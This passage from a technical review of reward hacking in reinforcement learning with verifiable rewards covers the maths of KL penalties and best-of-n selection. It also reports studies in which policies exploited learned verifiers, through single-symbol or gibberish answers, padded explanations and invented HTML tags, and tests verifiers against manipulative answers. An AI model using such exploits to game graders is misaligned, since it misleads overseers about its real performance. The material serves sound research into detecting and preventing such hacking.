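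DAPO's filter can fail when scores are graded. The four scores around 0.98 differ slightly, so a filter that removes only groups with a standard deviation of exactly zero would keep this group. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* examines this problem in cases where the filter uses a score that includes extra reward terms. A trainer could instead filter on the yes/no verdict, set a minimum standard deviation, or enlarge ε, the constant that many implementations add to the denominator to prevent division by zero. With ε = 0.1, the four advantages would shrink to about ±0.01 and ±0.03, while those in an evenly split yes/no group would still be ±0.83.

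### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty gives the strength of optimisation a precise meaning. For a single prompt, the trainer maximises

Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

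β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, as stated earlier. For two responses a and b, the constant Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Suppose an accepted error is initially 1/10,000 as common as honest answers and scores 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, the exponential factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the ratio of errors to honest answers rises to only about 0.005. With β = 0.02, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the ratio reaches about 2.2, so the error is now more common. The two are equally common at β = 0.2 / log 10,000, or about 0.022. Lowering β a little too far can therefore turn a policy that almost never hacks into one that hacks most of the time.

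The form of the score sets the size of the gap r(a) − r(b). In the next table, an honest answer has a logit of 3, and the error again starts at a ratio of 1 to 10,000. The logit reward has a larger β because logits cover a wider range than probabilities.

| Reward | Final ratio if the error's logit is 6 | Final ratio if the error's logit is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, β = 1 | 0.002 | 16 |
| Probability, β = 0.02 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 |
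| Yes/no, any β | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With the logit reward, the penalty keeps one error rare but not the other, even though β is the same for both. The bounded rewards keep both errors rare because the honest answer already earns nearly all the available reward.

They offer much less protection on problems that the policy can't solve. If the classifier rejects the honest attempts and accepts the error, the gap between their yes/no scores is 1. With β = 0.05, the ratio rises from 1:10,000 to about 49,000:1. The formula also describes only the end point of training, not the path to it.

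A KL penalty also makes random errors more costly. Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ for the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ for the rate at which it rejects right ones. If the errors are random, the average reward gap between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Random verifier errors multiply the average score gap between right and wrong answers by J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. In the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, this has the same effect as raising the penalty's weight from β to β / J. If the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, J is 0.6, and a β of 0.05 acts like 0.083. The stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model, including its mistakes. This agrees with Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that random errors mostly slow learning but can also lower final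 accuracy when training includes KL regularisation.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection from the reference model applies optimisation pressure without training, and a larger n means stronger pressure. Suppose that no two responses have the same score and that each single response is very rare. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), and the divergence from the reference model is

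KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 1.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. The bound is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, as it often is for long texts.

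The bound can be far too high for yes/no rewards. In Beirami and colleagues' example, a model has two equally likely outputs with rewards of 0 and 1. The bound grows without limit as more samples are drawn, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Once one sample has earned the maximum reward, drawing more changes nothing.

This has a useful consequence for a verifier that accepts every correct response. If it accepts a fraction p of the reference model's responses and a share q of those are errors, best-of-n with random tie-breaking returns a correct response with probability

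( 1 − (1 − p)^n ) · (1 − q)

This rises with n and levels off at 1 − q. Selection never increases the hacked share for a given prompt, because it treats all accepted responses alike.

With a graded score, stronger optimisation can make a rare error common. Suppose an error has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the highest score of all. Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, returns the error about 1% of the time when n is 100 and about 63% of the time when n is 10,000. Best-of-n can never make a response more than n times as likely as it was in the reference model. The KL-penalised optimum has no such fixed limit, because the odds of one response over another grow exponentially with the gap between their rewards.

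Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the risks of different methods. As Wahi argues, a policy can move far from its starting point in directions where the evaluator is accurate, or move only slightly and concentrate on a nearby exploit.

### The rise and fall of true reward

The best-known measurements of optimisation pressure predate RLVR. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard for true reward, because human judgements of many responses were too expensive. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

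The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score's gain:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy model and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, which is four times the divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000.

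Larger proxy models and more training data delayed or reduced the decline. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner, but the study compared only these two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, but its gold score peaked higher when the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores.

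The researchers also varied the KL penalty. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, as early stopping would. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scores partly selects noise. If the true reward is also normally distributed, the gold score then improves more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that additional length no longer indicates quality.

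Later work has narrowed the conclusions. Beirami and colleagues corrected the divergence formula behind the best-of-n results, though the correction matters little for long responses. Khalaf and colleagues found that selection can produce patterns other than a rise followed by a fall, so the fitted curves summarise one family of reward models and are not a general law.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that true reward depends on more than divergence. They trained Pythia 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, to summarise posts, again with a larger reward model as the gold standard. Periodically replacing the penalty's reference model with the current policy gave higher gold scores than any fixed penalty they tried. The share of summaries that beat the reference summaries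 rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method made no real difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

Lowering β did not work as well as these resets, although in theory the two should be equivalent. Each full round of KL-penalised optimisation multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so the optimum after i rounds is the same as the optimum of a single round with a penalty of β / i. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the path that training takes.

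### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to its reference model and still get an enormous reward without doing better work if the proxy reward has heavy-tailed errors. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0, so extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare.

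Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million responses. If the policy makes such errors once in 1,000 responses, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10. The divergence is about

0.001 · log( 0.001 / 0.00000001 ) − 0.001 ≈ 0.01

If the policy instead chooses errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 responses, the reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.00015. The policy can keep this gain while shrinking the divergence towards zero by choosing rarer and more extreme errors. Almost all of its responses are the same as before, so the true reward barely changes.

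With light tails, this strategy requires too much KL divergence. If the error exceeded t with probability e^(−t), making errors above 10,000 occur once in 1,000 responses would require about 10 nats, so the divergence would grow as fast as the gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward arbitrarily high.

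Researchers tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. Scores for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and so did most of the results for random text. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit without diverging far from the original model. Using the best result in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The searches were limited, and reward models have changed since then.

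Light-tailed error isn't enough to prevent hacking. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the error is normally distributed for responses of middling quality and zero for very good and very bad ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but selecting strongly for high scores still fails because almost all the extreme scores come from middling responses. They suspect that a similar dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

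A bounded score prevents the catastrophic form of reward hacking, in which rare but extremely large scoring errors inflate the average reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so a policy gains at most 0.001 by triggering an error once in 1,000 responses. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.01, average proxy reward and average true reward can each change by at most 0.07. At a divergence of 2, the limit reaches 1, so the inequality no longer restricts the change. A policy that gives an empty answer to every prompt can therefore earn almost the full proxy reward and no true reward, even though the scoring errors have no heavy tail.

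The bound must also apply to each response's score before averaging. If the trainer instead averaged unbounded scores and passed the result through a sigmoid, rare enormous scores could still dominate the average. Kwa and colleagues show that nearly optimal policies would then stay close to the reference model and gain almost no true reward.

Bounding the reward can distort the goal if the true reward has extreme values. In one example, a share-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Correctness has a natural maximum, so bounding a verifier's score causes little of this distortion.

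### Remedies that limit optimisation

A KL penalty, early stopping and a bounded score all reduce the reward that a policy can gain from the classifier's errors, but none of them identifies the errors. A KL penalty also limits improvement. Early stopping avoids some of that lost improvement if the trainer can find the peak of the true reward, but the proxy can't be used to locate the peak because it is still rising at that point. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold model. A trainer without one needs a set of responses that people or exact checks have scored. Moya and colleagues prove that regularisation based only on the policy and the verifier can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

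Some recent RLVR recipes have no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The penalty slows training, and it has less reward hacking to prevent when the check is exact. The argument for dropping it is weaker when a learned classifier supplies the reward. These models now have successors, whose recipes may differ.

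Ackermann and colleagues propose to replace the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which maximises

J(θ) − γ · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

Here γ sets the strength of a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward. The argument for flat maxima depends on the assumption that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses. If the proxy reward differs sharply between two similar responses but the true reward does not, at least one of the proxy's scores must be wrong. A policy at a sharp maximum often produces such pairs, so the proxy is less accurate there.

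The method estimates the extra term by computing the gradient twice, at the current parameters and at slightly shifted ones. Each policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO. In one set of runs, a rule-based check supplied the reward. In the other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct read the question, the reference answer and the response, then scored the response from 1 to 5. The table shows the accuracy on test questions.

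| Training | 0.5B policy, rules | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rules | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the policies learned to add brackets and invented HTML tags that raised the judge's score. The 1.5B policy lost almost all its ability to answer correctly, and either form of regularisation prevented this. With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy by 8 points, whereas gradient regularisation improved accuracy in every case. Both policies still did worse with the judge and gradient regularisation than with rule-based rewards and no regularisation. The 0.5B figures are averages over three runs, while the 1.5B figures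 come from single runs.

The length of the gradient rose when hacking began, so trainers could perhaps use it as a warning. However, the theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and language models choose discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also concede that their method could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. They did not see this happen, but the gradient-flow equations show how it could. With a yes/no reward, the gradient shrinks to zero as the acceptance rate approaches 100%, whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. A policy that has fully learned to write "Thought Process:" for a judge that always accepts it is therefore at a perfectly flat maximum. The penalty might make that policy harder to reach, but it does not push the policy away from the maximum once it is there.

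## What happened when models were trained against learned verifiers?

When trained against learned verifiers, some policies improved more than they did with rules, some stopped improving, and some collapsed into empty or meaningless answers. The reward rises in all of these cases, so researchers need a second measure of correctness, not used in training, to tell them apart.

### Rules and learned verifiers on fixed responses

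The most detailed comparison is *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which Huang and colleagues first released as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. Before training anything, they tested verifiers on 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, including some for science questions, and agreed closely with them (a kappa of 0.93).

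The researchers measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three rule-based verifiers all had at least 99% precision. Average recall was 86% for the simplest, which mostly compares strings, and 92% to 93% for the two that interpret mathematical notation. On the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1, recall ranged from 78% to 88%. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, recall was only 35% to 58%.

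Recall also fell as the model writing the responses became stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve some complex problems, and rules often fail to recognise their answers. A rule-based check may therefore reject more correct answers as training improves the policy.

Learned verifiers then checked only the responses that Hugging Face's rule-based checker, the best known of its kind, had rejected. About one in six of these responses was correct. Without further training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, accepted 49% of the correct responses, and 68% of the responses it accepted were correct.

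The researchers fine-tuned this model to make it a better verifier and named the result R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. They had the model judge responses to 1,000 problems several times, kept the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o, and trained it on about 20,000 of them. Fine-tuning raised its recall to 62% and its precision to 73%.

### The reward that left the oracle behind

Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, using the hybrid design, in which the learned verifier judges only what the rules reject. Each batch had 1,024 problems with eight responses per problem, and they used no KL penalty.

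The policy's best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% with rules alone. Adding the untrained verifier raised it to 57.3% but increased training time by 25.7%. With the fine-tuned verifier, the policy reached only 55.6% and then collapsed, although the researchers had expected this verifier to outperform the untrained one because it was more accurate.

GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems sampled at each checkpoint, providing an oracle reward to compare with the training reward. The two matched for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, while the oracle reward eventually fell steeply. The policy was answering with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long strings of random characters.

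The policy had generated about 3.7 million responses by then, at 8,192 per batch. A shorter experiment would not have revealed any problem with the verifier.

The verifier's written reasoning shows how the exploit worked. In one case the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was "{". The verifier filled in the missing value from the reference, treated the policy's answer as {0.3}, a set containing only 0.3, and classified the two as equivalent. In another case it copied a string of gibberish and then reported a match without comparing anything.

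The same verifier failed on two more datasets. On Skywork-OR1, its reward diverged from the oracle's at about step 400, and the policy's best accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with rule-based verification. On WebInstruct-Verified, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, down from 36.4% before training.

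Another learned verifier, general-verifier, gave the best results on both datasets. It raised accuracy to 60.6% after training on Skywork-OR1 and to 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, where rules reached 41.4%. Huang and colleagues found no evidence of hacking in these runs. The case for learned verifiers is therefore strongest in the science runs, where the rules missed more than half of the correct answers.

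### Accuracy did not predict resistance

Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers by replacing the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative text, such as empty symbols, gibberish and claims that the answer was correct. The table compares each verifier's results on the rule-rejected responses with how often, on average, it accepted these attacks.

| Verifier | Type | Precision | Recall | Attacks accepted | Hacking in training |
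|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Generative, untrained | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | Not seen |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Generative, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | Yes, on three datasets |
| general-verifier | Generative, fine-tuned | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | Not seen |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | Discriminative, fine-tuned | 79% | 62% | 0.1% | No training run |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Discriminative, fine-tuned | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | Not seen |

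Fine-tuning made the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier better at judging ordinary answers but easier to fool. Its training examples came from models attempting to solve the problems, so they included few answers like "{".

The attack results did not predict training outcomes well either. The untrained verifier accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish, yet no policy exploited it. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of the symbols but only 10.6% of the gibberish, and gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy learned. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained verifier. But the runs started from the same policy, so weakness alone doesn't explain why it exploited only the fine-tuned verifier, and chance may have played a part.

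Accuracy matters when the differences are large. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2026), who built another benchmark named *VerifyBench*. Training against judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while training against judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved it. Beyond a certain level, greater accuracy may bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi also report that xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved training results by only 0.8 points.

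### Discriminative and generative verifiers

The two xVerify models accepted almost none of the attacks. Huang and colleagues give two possible reasons. Discriminative verifiers like these write no reasoning before their verdict, so a misleading answer has no reasoning to disrupt. They are also trained mainly to separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas generative verifiers learn to produce many kinds of text and may pick up irrelevant cues.

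xVerify-3B-Ia was tested in one training run of 550 steps, again behind a rule-based check. The training reward never exceeded the oracle's by more than 0.004. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at the end.

This is encouraging, but xVerify-3B-Ia was also larger and more accurate than the verifier that failed. The smaller xVerify model is a better comparison because it had the same recall as the failed verifier and only a third of its parameters. It accepted 0.1% of the attacks, while the failed verifier accepted 18.8%. This suggests that the difference came from the type of verifier or its training data, not from size or accuracy. However, the study did not include training a policy against the smaller model.

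The success of general-verifier shows that a generative verifier can also be trained against without being hacked. But *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li et al.) reports that hacking still occurred in its experiments when general-verifier supplied the reward. Discriminative models can also fail, as did the reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. The evidence supports choosing a discriminative verifier for comparing a short answer with a reference, but it doesn't show that such verifiers are safe in general.

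### A task with an exact true reward

Huang and colleagues' oracle, GPT-4o, is also a learned verifier, so it could make mistakes too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward.

The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's request. The decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains passwords. The policy sees the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining which features were responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the decision for every one.

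From this the program finds each minimal sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be dropped. Let E be the features that the explanation cites, R all the features that appear in any minimal sufficient reason, and m one such reason. The precision P and recall Q of the explanation are

P = |E ∩ R| / |E|

Q = the largest value of |E ∩ m| / |m| over all m

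The true reward is the F1 score, 2PQ / (P + Q), where P is precision and Q is recall, minus penalties if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision. An explanation that cites eight features, only three of which matter, has a precision of 0.375. If those three form a complete reason, its recall is 1 and its true reward is 0.55 before any penalties.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of flawed verifier. Three check too little. The outcome-only verifier checks only whether the explanation states the right decision, the sufficiency verifier measures how far the cited features determine the decision, and the recall-only verifier rewards Q but not P. Two others use poor information. One treats related features as the same, and the other uses an outdated set of rules with one rule missing. The last two can misread the explanation. One randomly adds or removes cited features,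 and the other uses a language model to identify them.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Before training any policy, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error. They wrote explanations of known quality for 60 requests. Some were accurate, some incomplete, and some padded with every feature. They then compared pairs with different true rewards and calculated

selection error = P(the worse one scores higher) + ½ · P(the two tie)

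Selection error is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Harmless inflation, such as Wahi's R + c, doesn't affect it. The researchers also recorded whether each verifier's scores averaged above the true reward (optimistic) or below it (pessimistic).

The policy was Qwen3-4B. After supervised training, it had a true reward of 0.731 on requests governed by rules it had not seen. Each run then trained it for 150 steps, with eight explanations per step and group-relative advantages. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

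| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random misreading, 5% per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random misreading, 15% per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random misreading, 30% per feature | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Related features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
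| One rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from a second audit, which used the training tasks.

### Padding, starvation, dilution and no harm

The policies trained with the sufficiency verifier learned to pad their explanations with extra features. In the first run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 on the test requests, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Citing more features can only make a set more sufficient, and the verifier did not penalize irrelevant ones. The recall-only verifier didn't penalize them either, and it led to the same padding. The padded explanations were slightly shorter than the originals, so a length check would have missed the problem.

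The outcome-only verifier reduced each response to one number, which led to stagnation rather than an exploit. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so all eight explanations usually got the same score, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Its true reward went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error.

Random misreading weakened the training signal. With a 15% chance of error per feature, about 80% of explanations with ten features (1 − 0.85¹⁰) have at least one feature misread. The policies trained with this noise ended up worse than they started. In an earlier set of runs without gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, the same noise drove the true reward down to 0.083. One policy trained with the exact verifier also collapsed in those runs, to 0.401, so training was fragile even without noise.

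The other verifiers did no clear harm. The outdated rules gave scores far below the true reward, but they ranked explanations almost correctly, and the policy improved as much as it did with the exact verifier. The LLM judge's scores had looked too generous before training, and the researchers informally expected the policy to hack it, but its selection error was low and it did no measurable harm.

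However, this judge, a Claude Haiku model, had an easier task than most. It listed the features that each explanation cited, and a program calculated the reward from that list, so the judge never had to decide whether an explanation was good. The result also comes from a single run.

### What the audit could and could not predict

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted their results with a simple formula. Let damage be the true reward of the policies trained with the exact verifier minus that of the policy in question. Then

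damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error on the training tasks, and u is the share of steps in which the scores differed and the policy could therefore learn. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the predicted damage was 0.21, compared with an actual 0.20. For the outcome-only verifier, the predicted damage was 0.07, less than half the actual 0.16.

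The researchers conclude that optimistic errors do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of distortion reaching the policy. That comparison depends heavily on u. The sufficiency verifier and the 15% misreading had similar selection errors on the training tasks (0.209 and 0.192) and did similar damage (0.20 to 0.23 and 0.19 to 0.22). The sufficiency verifier counts as more harmful by this measure only because the policy learned nothing from between a third and a half of its steps.

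The size of the damage did not replicate. The researchers rewrote the training program and repeated the experiment in eight configurations with Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier again did damage in all ten runs, but the damage ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. In three runs, it was within two standard errors of zero. The researchers also changed the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training, but none of these changes explained the difference.

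A stronger starting policy made hacking worse for Phi-3.5-mini. When additional supervised training raised the true reward of its exact-verifier control from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage from the sufficiency verifier rose from 0.017 to 0.087. All the policies had about 4 billion parameters, so the experiments provide little evidence about much larger ones. The audit also requires examples with known true rewards, which are hard to obtain for essays or open-ended research.

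The researchers also tested the policies on real access rules published by companies and open-source projects. The padded policy cited nearly every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 was among the lowest. It still had the highest F1 score of the six models tested, at 0.779, although the differences in F1 were within the margin of error. Citing everything carries little penalty on these rules, so F1 hid the padding, which became clear when precision and recall were examined separately.

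### Other collapses

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, whether a policy collapsed varied with the random seed. Li and colleagues trained small policies with GRPO on MATH and GSM8K, using Qwen3-30B as a judge that answered yes or no, and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. Five of the ten policies collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K. Most of the collapsed MATH policies settled on empty answers within about 170 steps, according to Gupta and Joshi. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to reject strings that had fooled it, none of the policies collapsed on either dataset.

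If half of runs collapse, a single run has an even chance of looking safe, and three runs would all look safe one time in eight. This weakens the reassuring results for xVerify-3B-Ia and for Arunkumar and colleagues' LLM judge, each of which comes from one run. A single collapse also doesn't show that a verifier always fails.

The policies of Zhao and colleagues and of Ackermann and colleagues, described earlier, also collapsed when general-purpose judges supplied the reward. Process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, have failed as well. Gupta and Joshi describe a run from *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) that used such a model to reward whole responses. At a model size of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with a process reward model and then rephrased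 its responses. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the apparent progress came from wording. Policies in that study also hacked a reward model that had resisted direct attacks, which is further evidence that tests on fixed text can miss weaknesses that policies exploit during training.

### Studies in which noise was tolerable

Other studies, several of which Gupta and Joshi summarise, have found that policies can learn from quite unreliable rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained policies on programming problems and reversed some of the rewards. When they reversed all the rewards for up to 15% of the groups, the best validation result stayed within 2 points of the result without noise. Reversing 10% of individual rewards did more harm, lowering the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

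The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight responses in a group are correct and noise reverses every reward, the scores are still equal, so the group has no effect. But if noise reverses only one reward, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65. With a 10% error rate, at least one reward changes in 57% of groups of eight.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. At 50% it learned nothing, which fits the formula J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ because J is then zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

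When a policy improves after training with a noisy verifier, part of the improvement may come from something other than the verifier. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi discuss, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems.

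*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives only limited support to the idea that training tolerates verifier errors. Its methods recovered much of the lost accuracy by adjusting the update for known or estimated error rates. Without the adjustment, noise seriously reduced accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on a general science test fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

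In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, training tolerated artificial noise, but this tolerance did not extend to every real verifier. When a learned verifier with 4 billion parameters supplied the reward, progress stalled at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a verifier with 30 billion parameters.

### Which errors cost more?

The exploits in this literature require a verifier that accepts wrong answers, but studies conflict on whether these errors harm training more than rejecting correct answers does. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) added random errors of both kinds to rewards on GSM8K. Arunkumar and colleagues report that rejecting correct answers did more damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a conflicting result from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), in which Rad, Filom and colleagues trained policies on programming problems.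 At J = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when the noise mostly accepted wrong programs and 16.0 when it mostly rejected correct ones, compared with 20.8 without noise.

The difficulty of the task might explain the disagreement. Suppose a policy is right a fraction a of the time and the verifier's errors are random. The average reward is m = ρ⁺ + J·a. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the average gap between the advantages of a right and a wrong answer is about

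J / √( m(1 − m) )

For a policy that is right 80% of the time, the gap is 2.5 with a perfect verifier. It falls to 2.0 if the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers, and to 1.4 if it rejects 30% of right ones. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, the last two figures swap. Rejecting right answers would therefore do more harm on easy tasks, and accepting wrong answers would do more harm on hard ones. This matches the results on GSM8K, an easy benchmark, and on programming problems with a final score near 20%. The calculation assumes each group has average accuracy, and it needs experimental confirmation.

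### How far random and systematic errors explain the results

The difference between random and systematic errors, which Egashira and colleagues tested in their arithmetic task, explains much of the conflict between these findings. Most studies of tolerance to verifier errors used random errors, while most collapses came from verifiers with errors that the policy could reliably trigger.

Some systematic errors fall between these extremes because the policy can't turn them into a general strategy. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with mistakes the model tended to make. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing 10% of the references reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them reduced it by 9.8 points. Each wrong reference rewarded one mistake on one question,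 so the damage grew gradually instead of spreading to every question at once.

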